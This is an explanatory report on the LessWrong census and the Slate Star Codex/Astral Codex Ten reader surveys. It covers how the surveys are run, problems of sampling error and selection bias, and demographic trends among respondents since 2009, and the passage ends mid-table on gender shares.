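# Surveys of the rationalist community: demographics, beliefs and views on AI risk

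## What are the rationalist surveys, and how are they run?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason better and who mostly met online. Its centre is LessWrong, a forum opened in 2009, where people discuss human reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of artificial intelligence. The forum's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Members tend to attach probabilities to their beliefs, and they study the biases psychologists have catalogued so that they can try to correct for them. The community has little to do with the seventeenth-century philosophers who are also called rationalists.

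Much of the community grew up around a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who also wrote on LessWrong. He started it as Slate Star Codex and now runs it as Astral Codex Ten, or ACX. The encyclopedia entry *Slate Star Codex* quotes a 2026 article in Harper's Magazine in which Sam Kriss called Alexander "a titanic figure in this scene". The blog has far more readers than LessWrong, and some of them probably have no other tie to the community. Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good.

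Most of the figures cited about rationalists come from two series of online questionnaires, the LessWrong census and Alexander's survey of his blog's readers. Unlike a national census, which aims to count everyone, the LessWrong census counts only the people who choose to fill it in.

### Who has run the census

Alexander started the LessWrong survey in the forum's first spring. According to the dates in *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, he asked for volunteers in late April 2009 and published results on 12 May. He ran the survey again in November 2011 and then every autumn up to 2014.

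There was no survey in 2015. In March 2016 a user called Elo posted the "diaspora" survey, which was meant to reach people who had moved from the forum to other blogs and sites. It drew the largest response of the series, and another user, namespace, published an analysis of the answers in four parts between May and September. Namespace then ran the 2017 survey, which got about a tenth as many responses, and a few weeks after opening it posted an essay titled *HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family*. In June 2020 a user named B Jacobs ran a small survey that covered only demographics.

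The current run of censuses grew out of a November 2022 thread, *2022 LessWrong Census* (2022), in which a user named Matt He asked whether there would be one that year. One participant argued that people will get through a long form more easily if they can decide every few minutes whether to continue, rather than commit to half an hour in advance. The idea that caught on was to put a short core of questions first and treat the rest as a bonus. A user called Screwtape opened the 2022 census on 30 January 2023 and has organised every one since, with the quick, general questions near the top. Respondents can skip any question and submit the form at any point.

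Screwtape, who works on improving rationalist meetups around the world, calls the census "unofficial" because Screwtape does not work for LessWrong. Even so, one section of the form contains questions that the forum's staff ask for.

The table gives the number of people who answered each survey. The counts come from Screwtape's running lists, except for the last two blog figures, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* and *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

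| Year in the survey's name | LessWrong census | Blog survey (SSC, later ACX) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,981 |
| 2025 | no results by June 2026 | 5,975 |

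The 2025 census opened on 7 December 2025 and closed in January 2026. Screwtape had planned to publish an analysis later that month, but the forum's index still listed none in June 2026, so the 2024 census is the latest with results. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) shows no survey among the blog's posts up to mid-April 2026. Alexander released a 2026 questionnaire after that, but the table has no figure for it.

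Screwtape names each census after the year it opens, except for the 2022 census, while Alexander names each blog survey after the year it closes. Alexander opened the 2019 survey to people who had read a post before 27 December 2018, and the 2025 survey was due to close around 5 January. The 2024 census is therefore best compared with the 2025 blog survey, which ran in the same winter and drew about 21 times as many responses.

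The two groups of respondents also overlap. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape reported that 88 of the 184 people (47.8%) who answered a question about that year's ACX survey had also taken it. So when the two surveys agree, it is partly because some of the same people filled in both.

The census has shrunk so much since 2016 that one percentage point in the 2024 census represents fewer than three people. Screwtape attributed part of the latest drop to weaker promotion in a busy December.

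### Where the questions come from

Each census starts as a copy of the one before. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape set out the routine: post a draft at the start of November, take suggestions for a month, open the form in December, close it in early January, and publish data and analysis by the end of that month. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) gave the same timetable. Alexander was already inviting criticism before the 2012 census.

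For the 2025 survey, Screwtape set a question budget for each of sixteen sections. Probability got the most questions, with 15, followed by sex and gender with 10. Politics, the basics of using LessWrong, and involvement in the community got 7 each. The budgets total 95 questions. A rationalist with much more survey experience had advised asking at most about 70, and Screwtape admitted failing to get down to that number.

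The demographic questions and many of the probability questions recur, which makes it possible to compare results across years. Screwtape replaces a couple of the other probability questions every year, along with the main calibration question (a factual question, followed by one about how sure the respondent is of the answer). Some questions remain mostly because nobody has removed them. As Screwtape understands it, the IQ section grew because Alexander was once curious about something, and it then "just kind of stuck around". In the 2025 draft, Screwtape was inclined to cut most of that section and most of the politics questions. A set of questions about people's use of language models was added in 2024 and lasted one year.

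Screwtape also invited one question from each of several offshoots of the forum, including the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning techniques), the forecasting scene, AI alignment and effective altruism. An instructor at ESPR, a summer programme on rationality, proposed "How long have you had the current biggest issue in your life?" After the census opened, a respondent asked whether this meant how long the issue had existed or how long the person had been trying to solve it. Public drafting catches some ambiguities like this, but not all, and Screwtape was still fixing typos in one question after people had begun to answer.

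The purpose of the census has shifted slightly over time. *The LessWrong Community Census*, Screwtape's introduction to the series, lists two purposes, first to practise drawing true conclusions from messy data and second to learn about the forum's users. By late 2025, Screwtape also wanted the census to test each year whether the community's methods make people reason better, so it now includes tests of common reasoning errors alongside questions about age and employment.

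Alexander runs his blog survey mostly by himself. In Slate Star Codex's *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey*, he invited anyone who had ever read a post to take part, even if they didn't feel like regulars. In Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, he told readers to expect 20 to 30 minutes of questions and offered free one-year subscriptions to five randomly chosen respondents. He uses the answers to learn who reads the blog, to try to replicate psychology findings, and to test his own hypotheses, such as whether birth order matters or whether mathematical interests are associated with a way of eating corn. For years he turned down other people's questions because accepting them all would have filled a whole new survey. In 2021 he announced a separate survey for readers' research projects.

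### How to read a result

For questions with fixed options Screwtape prints the number of people who chose each option and their share of everyone who answered that question. Very small groups often go into "Other". Numerical answers get a denser line. The ages in the 2024 census look like this:

32 + 10.1 (25, 31, 37) [n=274]

The first number is the mean, the sum of all the ages divided by the number of people. The second is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ages are. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each person's age and the mean. The plus sign stands in for the "±" that many authors would print.

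The three numbers in round brackets are the quartiles. If the 274 respondents are ordered from youngest to oldest, the person a quarter of the way along is 25, the person halfway along is 31 (the median), and the person three quarters of the way along is 37. Half of the respondents are between 25 and 37. The last figure, n, is the number of people who answered this question. It can be far below the survey's total because people skip questions or stop early.

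With ages the mean and the median nearly agree. Often they don't, and an invented example shows why. Suppose five people guess how many stations there are in Tokyo, and their guesses are 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. In the census's notation that is

200 + 70.7 (150, 200, 250) [n=5]

Now let the fifth person write 30,000 where the guess had been 300:

6140 + 11930.1 (150, 200, 250) [n=5]

One answer has multiplied the mean by thirty, to a value far from anybody's guess. The quartiles have not changed, and the median is still 200, however extreme the last answer is. Changing one answer by D changes the mean of n answers by D/n, so one respondent can move the mean to any value with a large enough D, but about half of the respondents would have to give wild answers to do the same to the median.

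Screwtape really did put a question about Tokyo's stations in the 2024 census, and the result was

729.1 + 3546.2 (90, 200, 400) [n=241]

Here the mean is well above the third quartile, so more than three quarters of the respondents guessed below the mean. Of the 241 people, 113 answered below 200, 21 said exactly 200 and 107 went higher. Guesses could not go below zero, so low guesses could pull the mean down only a little, while 33 people guessed 1,000 or more and pulled it up. The mean and standard deviation also show that somebody guessed more than 17,000, because when no answer is negative, the average of the squared answers cannot be larger than the mean times the largest answer.

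If a quantity can't be negative and its standard deviation is larger than its mean, a few huge answers are probably distorting the mean, and the median is more reliable. Screwtape responds to this by sorting the answers into ranges. The headline figures normally include the extreme answers, and Screwtape sometimes adds a second version without them.

### What the public can download

Alexander releases his data in two parts. The first is a page showing the totals for each question. These include everyone who took part, because Google Forms cannot limit them to people who agreed to share their answers. He therefore deletes anything that could identify an individual, such as long written replies, and leaves the percentages. He reasons that knowing what share of respondents are Canadian and what share have ADHD does not let a reader identify a Canadian with ADHD.

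The second layer is a spreadsheet with one row per person. Each row links a person's answers together, so the same reasoning no longer holds. The spreadsheet includes only people who consented, about 5,500 of the 5,975 respondents in 2025. Alexander removes email addresses, some written answers, some questions about sex, and some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly. He also rounds ages to the nearest ten years, removes the more detailed ethnicity question, and deletes the names of countries with fewer than ten respondents, because the only reader in a country such as Madagascar would be easy to identify. Researchers who need more data can write to him and explain why, and he says he will probably send it.

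These edits limit what others can do with the file. In the 2025 data, Alexander changed every income above $1,000,000 to exactly $1,000,000. A year earlier, he had replaced such incomes with the word "high". A mean income calculated from the 2025 file will be too low, but the edit doesn't change the median. Ages in ten-year groups are precise enough to compare the young with the old, but not to track a change of a year or two.

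Asking for karma, the score LessWrong users build up from other users' votes, creates a privacy risk because karma is visible on the forum and an exact figure can point to one account. The census form warns respondents about this, invites them to round, and lets anyone with 15,000 or more enter 15,000. One respondent to the 2025 census described another way to protect privacy, which was to enter a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on the true score. This makes the individual harder to trace, and the average stays usable because the errors roughly cancel out over a large group.

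## Whom do the surveys reach, and what can volunteers' answers show?

In the 2024 census, 62 of the 260 people who answered the question (23.8%) said they belonged to the AI alignment community, meaning the people who work on, or closely follow, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. How well this figure estimates the share among all LessWrong users depends much more on who chose to answer than on how many did.

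### Sampling error and selection bias

Sampling error is the luck of the draw. If someone picks n people at random from a large group in which a share p has some trait, then about 95 times in 100 the share in the sample will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the true one. For a trait that half the group has, this comes to 5.9 percentage points either way with 279 people, and 1.3 points with the 5,975 who took the 2025 ACX survey. For the alignment question it is 5.2 points, so luck alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 19% and 29%.

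But the formula assumes that the respondents were picked at random, and they weren't. Statisticians would call the census a non-probability survey, because nobody knows how likely any given user was to end up in it. *Selection Bias* (2026), an introduction to the problem, gives the example of two economists estimating the average wage in a city. One downloads thousands of résumés from a job site, the other picks residents at random from a list, and both calculate an ordinary mean. Only the second can give a defensible margin of error. The census's 5.9 points is therefore the error that would remain if everything else had gone perfectly.

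Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a share p of LessWrong users belong to the alignment community, and suppose they are three times as likely as other users to fill in the census. Members and non-members then turn up among the respondents in the proportion 3p to 1 − p, so the share of members among respondents is

3p / (3p + 1 − p) = 3p / (1 + 2p)

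Setting this equal to 0.238 gives 3p = 0.238 + 0.476p, so p = 0.238 / 2.524, or 9.4%. If alignment people were instead a third as likely to answer, perhaps because they are busy, a true share of 48% would produce the same 23.8%. The calculation is easier in odds (the share with a trait divided by the share without it), because this kind of selection multiplies the true odds by the relative response rate, which is three in the first case and a third in the second.

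More respondents would not correct this error. With 26,000 answers to the alignment question, the margin of sampling error would shrink to half a percentage point, but the survey's estimate would still be 23.8% when the true figure was 9.4%.

The classic case is from 1975, when the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers whether they would have children if they had their lives to live over. More than 10,000 people replied, and 70% said no. With that many answers, the sampling error is under one point. But Econlib's *Selection Bias 1* (2008) reports that when the Kansas City Star asked a random sample of the city's residents, 94% said they would do it again. If Landers's readers felt the same way, those with regrets must have been about 37 times as likely to write in as those without. Good Housekeeping also put the question to its own volunteers, and 95% said yes. Compared with the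 random sample, Landers's result was off by at least 64 points and Good Housekeeping's by about one, but nobody could have told from the answers alone which result was accurate.

Rethink Priorities, which runs a large survey of effective altruists, writes in its *Methodology* that correcting for this is difficult or impossible without a benchmark, such as an election result, a compulsory national census, or a survey that pays so well that nearly everyone responds. The LessWrong census has no such benchmark, so without assumptions an analyst can infer very little from the answers about the forum's users as a whole. If 5,000 people used the forum in December 2024 (an invented figure), the share who belonged to the alignment community could be anywhere from 1.2%, if only the 62 who said yes belonged, to 96%, if everyone who didn't answer belonged too.

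### Who fills in the census

A factor of three is plausible because the respondents are plainly not typical users. In 2024, 74 of 273 (27.1%) had written at least one post that earned a front-page tag. Screwtape did not believe that 27% of all LessWrong users had done so, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who takes the survey. Only 45 respondents said they read the forum without an account. The meetup answers in *2022 Survey Results* have the same problem. In that survey, 19 people said they attended meetups regularly and 11 said they ran them regularly, but Screwtape doubted that more than half of the people who go to meetups also organise them.

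The timing of the replies suggests that frequent visitors to LessWrong were more likely to see the survey. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week, 10 in the second and two in each of the next two weeks. Someone who opened the site every day that first week would almost certainly have seen the survey, while someone who visits on one random day a month had about a one-in-four chance of visiting that week. This fourfold difference is separate from any difference in willingness to spend half an hour on the form.

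Previous respondents are also a growing share of the total.

| Census | Had taken one before | First time | Repeat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 | 131 | 24.7% |
| 2023 | 166 | 349 | 30.7% |
| 2024 | 140 | 119 | 51.7% |

(The shares also count the few people who preferred not to say.) Some of this increase is automatic, because the revived census had few recent respondents to draw on after a gap of several years, and each new census adds more. Most of the 2024 drop in responses came from first-timers, whose number fell by 230, or two thirds, from 2023. The number of repeat respondents fell by only 26.

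A change in the mix of regulars and first-timers can shift the results even if nobody has changed their mind. The regulars' share rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024. If the two groups differ by 30 points on some question, that rise alone moves the overall result by about six points. Something similar may have happened earlier, when the share of respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose by about ten points between 2016 and 2022. Screwtape guessed that fewer people had found the 2022 survey and that those who did were unusually keen on LessWrong. Comparing only first-timers across years partly solves the problem, and the census makes this possible by asking about earlier participation every year. But there were only 119 first-timers in 2024, so the sampling error on a 50% result is about nine points.

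### What the 2023 promotion test found

How people hear about the census also matters. In 2023, Screwtape tried to measure this by asking people with rationalist audiences to announce the survey, recording who did so on which day, and tracking the daily number of responses.

Two announcements were followed by clear spikes in responses. The podcasts The Bayesian Conspiracy and The Mindkiller announced the census on 11 December, and LessWrong's staff put a banner on the forum's front page on 28 December. The spike from the podcasts was taller and the one from the banner lasted longer, but as far as Screwtape could tell, they brought in similar numbers overall. Screwtape could not pick out a bump from any other announcement above the noise, even knowing when to look.

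The comparison slightly understates the banner's effect, because anyone who would have responded to either the banner or the podcasts had already answered by the time the banner went up, and so was counted for the podcasts. The respondents' own accounts also don't match the graph well. When asked where they had found the link, 413 people (75.9%) said LessWrong, 91 said Discord, and only 16 named The Bayesian Conspiracy. Perhaps many listeners heard the episode and then went to LessWrong to look for the form. If so, they answered truthfully, but the self-reports greatly understate how many responses the podcasts brought in.

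Two shows with a particular kind of listener could apparently bring in as many respondents as LessWrong's front page. In 2024, 35 of 258 respondents (13.6%) counted themselves members of the Bayesian Conspiracy community, and Screwtape suspects the figure is so high partly because the podcast promotes the survey.

Recruitment has differed in nearly every recent census. The 2016 diaspora survey spread throughout the community, but in 2022 Screwtape deliberately didn't advertise, preferring respondents who would come across the form on LessWrong. The 2023 survey was promoted through podcasts and a banner, and promotion was weaker in 2024. A change of a few points between these years may reflect a change in the community, a change in who heard about the survey, or chance, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. Changes in wording make answers to some questions even harder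 to compare.

Alexander's survey reaches its audience more evenly, because every subscriber to the blog gets an email about it. It also seems to reach quieter readers. Alexander's comment section had given him the impression that his readers wanted ever tougher punishment for crime. Astral Codex Ten reported that in the 2025 survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Commenters are volunteers too, and their comments would have been a worse guide to the readership's views than the survey.

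### Who counts as a rationalist?

So far the target has been "LessWrong users", but most people who cite these surveys want to know about rationalists, and the community has no membership list. Even among people who took the 2024 LessWrong census, only 45.5% said outright that they were members of the LessWrong community, while 42.4% said "sorta" and 12.1% said no. Three respondents reported having been around for zero years, and one for an hour and a half. Screwtape admitted after the 2022 census to having no way to prove that only LessWrong users were taking it, but was happy to include outsiders because an analyst can filter them out or use them for comparison.

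The share of the blog's readers who count as rationalists depends heavily on the definition. The 2025 ACX survey asked, "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'rationalist'?" and 700 people (12.7%) said yes, 2,396 (43.6%) said "sorta", and 2,397 (43.6%) said no. Rationalists are about one in eight respondents if only "yes" counts, and more than half if "sorta" counts too. The 700 who said yes are two and a half times as many people as took the 2024 census. The split was similar three years earlier, when 936 of the 6,791 people in the public data (13.8%) said yes.

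Firm rationalists are only 23% of the two groups combined, so a combined figure mostly reflects the "sorta" group. Suppose 60% of firm rationalists and 20% of the "sorta" group hold some opinion (both figures are invented). Even if nobody's answer is biased, a writer who counts only firm rationalists will report that 60% of rationalists hold the opinion, while a writer who counts both groups will report 29% from the same survey.

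*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that the effective altruists who responded were lukewarm about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. A critic working with the larger EA Survey had argued that highly engaged effective altruists favour longtermist causes, while less engaged ones favour more immediate causes. The organisers replied that nearly all their respondents were highly engaged. But the EA Survey included hundreds of people who worked at effective altruist organisations or directly on the movement's causes, and their answers fit the pattern the critic had described. The two surveys' results therefore differed even among the most committed members.

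Some conclusions need neither a definition of the community nor a random sample. *Why I probably won't take your survey* (2014), a blog post objecting to online dialect surveys, distinguishes claims that some people do a thing from claims about people in general. To show that some English speakers say "less apples", a researcher needs only a few reliable examples. The blogger also accepts volunteer samples for pilot studies, but has "a huge problem" with general claims based on them in journals or the news. Similarly, 13 people in the 2024 census said they had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival, or were finishing the paperwork. If they were truthful, some people in this circle have arranged to be frozen, but it would be a much bigger claim to say that 5% of rationalists have.

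### Do correlations survive selection?

Alexander accepts much of this but thinks it matters less than critics suppose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022), he complained that people dismiss amateur internet surveys over selection bias as though professional studies had none. He pointed out that professional psychologists usually study undergraduates taking introductory psychology, or people who answered a flyer offering $10. As far as he knows, nobody has run a psychology study on a truly representative sample of the world's population.

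His defence is that the harm done by selection depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. Selection is disastrous for a poll, he wrote, because the share of students who own a smartphone is a poor guide to the share of Americans who do. It is "fine-ish" for testing a correlation. If potassium makes people cleverer, then students who eat more bananas should have higher IQs, and so should banana-eaters who aren't students. A correlation found in one group might not hold in another, but the way to judge that is to think about the mechanism and which groups it should apply to.

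Alexander himself gave a counterexample. At a prestigious college, family income may be unrelated to obesity, since most students are well off and eat in the same cafeteria. In the United States, poorer people are more likely to be obese. Worldwide, poorer people tend to be thinner, because some are starving. Each result would be correct for the group studied, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the others.

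Selection can also produce a correlation that exists only among respondents. In a group of 4,000 imaginary readers, half follow AI closely and half enjoy statistics. The two interests are unrelated, so there are 1,000 readers in each of the four combinations. The table shows how many fill in a survey under two patterns of response.

| Readers (1,000 of each) | Each interest multiplies the chance | Either interest is enough |
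|---|---|---|
| Follow AI and enjoy statistics | 300 | 300 |
| Follow AI only | 150 | 300 |
| Enjoy statistics only | 100 | 300 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |

In the middle column, following AI triples a person's chance of answering and enjoying statistics doubles it. The percentages are badly wrong, since 75% of respondents follow AI but only half of the readers do. Alexander's defence works in this situation because the answers still correctly show no correlation between the two traits. Two thirds of the AI followers who respond enjoy statistics (300 of 450), and so do two thirds of the other respondents (100 of 150).

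In the right-hand column, either interest is enough to get a person to answer, and having both adds nothing. The two interests are unrelated among the readers, but among respondents, 50% of the AI followers enjoy statistics (300 of 600), against 86% of everyone else (300 of 350). The gap appears because almost everyone who answered without an interest in AI did so because of an interest in statistics. An analyst who saw only the responses would wrongly conclude that following AI goes with disliking statistics.

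The same pattern of response can hide a real correlation. Among 3,500 readers, 1,000 might have both interests, 500 might only follow AI, 500 might only enjoy statistics and 1,500 might have neither interest. In that case, 67% of AI followers enjoy statistics, compared with 25% of the others. At the response rates in the right-hand column, 300, 150, 150 and 75 readers from these groups respond. Among the respondents, 67% of AI followers enjoy statistics, and so do 67% of the others.

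An exact rule covers all three cases. Measure the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of enjoying statistics among AI followers divided by the same odds among everyone else, so that 1 means no association. Selection multiplies the true odds ratio by

(response rate of both × response rate of neither) / (response rate of AI only × response rate of statistics only)

In the middle column this is (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.15 × 0.10) = 1, so the odds ratio is unchanged. In the right-hand column it is (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.30), or one sixth. A correlation is therefore safe from this kind of distortion if at least one of the two traits has no effect on who answers, or if their effects multiply. That makes Alexander's tests of birth order fairly safe, provided that firstborn readers are no more likely to answer than later-born readers. The correlation between time in the community and meetup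 attendance is less safe, because either might be enough to lead somebody to take the LessWrong census.

Screwtape tested that pair in 2022, when checking 44 things that might go with attending meetups. Time in the community had a correlation of 0.19 with attendance, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. If either trait was enough to bring people into the survey, the true figure among users is probably higher. Sampling error is also a problem. With about 160 people, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. About two of the 44 should pass that mark by luck, and four did. The largest, at 0.62, was with organising meetups, which is close to true by definition. Another was with thinking that other respondents had picked the same random number.

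How a survey recruits people affects how much we can trust its correlations. Aella concedes in *You don't need a perfectly random sample for useful data, jfc* that internet surveys bias the sample (a survey of sex workers will reach the ones who are online), but prefers a large general survey to one advertised on a forum devoted to its subject. People with a rare sexual interest who happen to take a survey about something else are probably more typical than those who respond to a survey about that interest. By this reasoning, the LessWrong census is a decent place to ask about blood donation but a worse one to ask what correlates with enthusiasm for rationalism, because that enthusiasm draws people to the census.

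### How far blog readers differ from the American public

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, published by Screwtape in November 2025, compares the 2025 ACX survey with the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of a random sample of American adults. Screwtape treated the blog's readers as a reasonable stand-in for the rationalist community because they far outnumber census respondents. Screwtape also warned that an AI had written much of the analysis code under a novice's direction.

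The last column of this table, added for this report, shows how much response rates would have to differ to produce the gap if the blog's readership had exactly the same make-up as the GSS sample. It gives the response rate among readers with the trait divided by the rate among readers without it.

| Trait | ACX 2025 | GSS 2024 | Selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.8% | 44.6% | 9 times |
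| Not religious | 77% | 27% | 9 times |
| Graduate or professional degree | 50.6% | 14.3% | 6 times |
| Student | 10.6% | 2.7% | 4 times |
| Married | 44% | 41% | 1.1 times |

The column gives some idea of which findings are robust, even though nobody thinks the readership resembles the American population. If men, people with graduate degrees and the non-religious were each three times as likely to answer as other readers, the true figures would be about 71% male, 25% with a graduate degree and 53% not religious, all still well above the American ones. Screwtape also finds that eight or nine in ten people at meetups seem to be men, which fits the survey. A threefold bias would badly distort the alignment figure, but the finding that readers are mostly male, highly educated and secular would still hold.

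Selection can skew random samples too. Women made up 55.4% of people in the GSS figures, which surprised Screwtape, but they are only about 51% of American adults. Researchers approach people at random, but not everyone agrees to take part. By 2016, fewer than one in ten of the Americans whom telephone pollsters tried to reach were responding. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches known facts about the population.

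Weighting the ACX survey to be half women would require counting each woman about 4.1 times and each man about 0.57 times. The weighted results would have the precision of a random sample of about 2,500 people instead of nearly 6,000. They would represent the American public only if women who read Alexander's blog thought like women who don't. If the aim is to describe rationalists, there is no official sex ratio to weight towards.

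Several of the comparisons fail for simpler reasons. The blog's readers had a mean age of 37.6 and a median of 40, compared with 50 and 49 in the GSS, but the ages in Alexander's public file are rounded, so the readers' median could only have been a multiple of ten. Among the blog's respondents, 65% chose the Democrats and 10% the Republicans, compared with 28% and 26% in the GSS. But 44% of the GSS sample called themselves independents, compared with 3% of the blog's, and Screwtape suspected that the two surveys treated loose party ties differently.

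The left-right comparison is worse. The ACX survey uses a scale from 1 to 10, and the GSS uses one from 1 to 7. Following an AI's suggestion, Screwtape converted between them by rank, placing the middle-ranked ACX reader at the middle of the GSS scale and the others outwards from there in order. This puts the median reader close to "moderate" whatever the readers actually believe, so it removes the difference the chart was supposed to show. Screwtape called the method statistically unsound.

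The two surveys asked different questions about AI, so their results aren't directly comparable. The GSS asked about AI taking over many jobs, and 40% of people were somewhat worried and 28% extremely worried. Alexander asked the blog's readers about existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, and the figures were 26% and 17%. Before checking the wording, Screwtape was baffled that one of the internet's main audiences for arguments about AI catastrophe seemed calmer than the general public.

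## Who are the respondents, and how have they changed since 2009?

In Screwtape's summary of the 2024 census, the typical respondent is a white American man of 32 who works with computers. He is straight, monogamous and not looking for a partner. He grew up Christian but is now an atheist, and he has been in the community for about six years. Screwtape then looked for a respondent who was typical on every question and found none. This isn't very surprising, because if the answers were unrelated to each other, only about 8% of respondents would give all six of these most common answers: American, white, cisgender man (a man whose sex at birth was male), straight, monogamous, and atheist without being spiritual.

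The table shows the main figures over time. The first row comes from Alexander's *Survey Results* (2009), and the mean ages for 2014 and 2016 come from *2022 Survey Results*. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Census | Mean age | Median age | Male | White, non-Hispanic | Lives in US | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27.2 | 25 | 96.4% | 93.7% | – | – |
| 2011 | 27.2 | 25 | 89.2% | 86.6% | – | 60.5% |
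| 2012 | 27.8 | 26 | 89.2% | 84.6% | 54.9% | 61.2% |
| 2014 | 27 | – | 87.2% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 28 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 30.1 | 28 | 88.5% | 82.7% | 51.1% | 72.3% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 29 | 89.3% | 78.9% | 49.6% | 69.5% |
| 2024 | 32 | 31 | 91.6% | 77.9% | 49.3% | 70.4% |

Most of the early percentages are shares of everyone who took the survey, while the later ones are shares of everyone who answered the question. The difference is about a percentage point.

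### Why the respondents are getting older

A commenter on the 2009 results worried that the forum's members were too young and wanted "an average age closer to 30". The average reached 30 in early 2023 and has kept rising.

The mean age rose by 4.2 years between 2012 and 2024, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.3 years, so chance differences in who answered can't explain the whole rise. The start of the rise is harder to date. Screwtape gives the mean for every survey from 2009 to 2014 as 27, but the 2012 figure was 27.8, so the mean may hardly have changed between 2012 and 2016. Most of the rise came after 2016.

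The obvious explanation for the rise in average age is that the same people have grown older. Screwtape contrasted a college campus, where the average age stays the same because a new class replaces each one that leaves, with Britney Spears's fans, who probably age together. LessWrong started out like the campus. In 2013, only 40% of respondents had taken the previous year's survey. If those people were of average age, being a year older added 0.4 years to the mean, and the other 60% needed to be only about eight months younger than average to offset it.

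By 2024 just over half of the respondents had taken an earlier census, so the aging of returning respondents had a larger effect on the mean age. It can't explain the whole rise of 1.5 years between 2023 and 2024, because the mean would have risen by only one year even if exactly the same people had answered both times. With half of them returning, aging explains about half a year. The rest could be chance, since the margin of error on the change is 1.4 years. It could also come from that year's fall in the share of first-timers. If first-timers were five years younger than returning respondents (an invented figure), that fall would add another year.

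A second possibility is that fewer young people are arriving. The share of respondents who were students fell from about 40% in 2012 to 20% in 2022, rose to 26% in 2023, and fell again to 19% in 2024. People in their twenties made up about 60% of respondents in 2011 and 43% in 2023. But people under 20 still made up 7% of respondents in the 2022 census and 8.5% in the next one.

"Fewer young arrivals" could mean that newcomers are older than they used to be, or that there are fewer newcomers of any age. Subtracting the average time in the community from the average age gives a rough idea of how old people were when they joined.

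| Census | Mean age | Mean years in the community | Approximate age on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 26.0 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2.2 | 25.6 |
| 2022 | 30.1 | 6.1 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 24.5 |
| 2024 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 25.4 |

The average age at which respondents joined the forum has barely changed, since those in 2024 were four years older than those in 2012 but had also been on it four years longer. This average covers all respondents, so it could hide a change among the most recent arrivals. The share of respondents who had been on the forum for a year or less fell from at least a quarter in 2012 to about a tenth in 2024. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the forum was only three years old in 2012 and nobody could have been on it for longer.

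The calculation can't show whether the community has fewer newcomers or the census has stopped reaching them. The 2016 survey was widely shared and the 2022 one was barely advertised, so the 2022 respondents would have been older and been members longer even if the community had not changed.

Screwtape tried to see the ageing directly. If an unusual number of 20-year-olds took the survey in 2011 and kept taking it, the age chart should have a bump that moves up by one year every year. The first two charts show possible signs of this, with peaks at 21 and 23 in 2011 and at 22 and 24 in 2012. Screwtape spent hours trying to quantify the pattern, without success.

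The gap between full censuses makes it harder to tell whether the same cohort grew older. Someone who was 22 in the spring of 2016 was 28 or 29 when the next full census, the 2022 one, opened in January 2023. By then the largest age group had shifted from people just out of college to people in their late twenties, which could mean either that a cohort had aged or that the census had lost its students. The 2022 census also had only 91 people in their twenties, or about nine for each year of age. Chance alone would routinely move such a count by three in either direction, so only a very large bump would have been visible.

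In 2012, answers about time in the community peaked at five years. Screwtape expected to find that peak at 15 years in the 2022 census, but found one at 16 and wondered whether there was an off-by-one error. The extra year may come from the census's timing, since people filled in the "2022" form in early 2023. Someone who dated their arrival to 2007 would have answered five in 2012 and 16 in the later census. If so, some of the earliest members are still answering, but they are too few to explain the rise in the average.

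Alexander's blog readers are older still. In the winter of the 2024 census, they were on average between five and six years older than the census respondents. That probably explains why more of them were married (44%, compared with 27% in the census) and had a graduate or professional degree (half, compared with 31%), and why fewer were students.

### Sex, gender, race and country

In 2009, 160 men and five women took the survey. Two years later, Alexander called the results "abysmally male-dominated" even though the women's share had nearly tripled, to 8.4%. The share rose to 11.9% in 2014 and was back at 8.4% in 2024. The fall since 2014 is about as large as chance alone could produce, so the safest reading is that for more than a decade, roughly one respondent in ten has been female by birth. The blog's readership is nearly as male.

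The proportion of transgender women has changed far more.

| Gender | 2012 | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 8.9% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Transgender women | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

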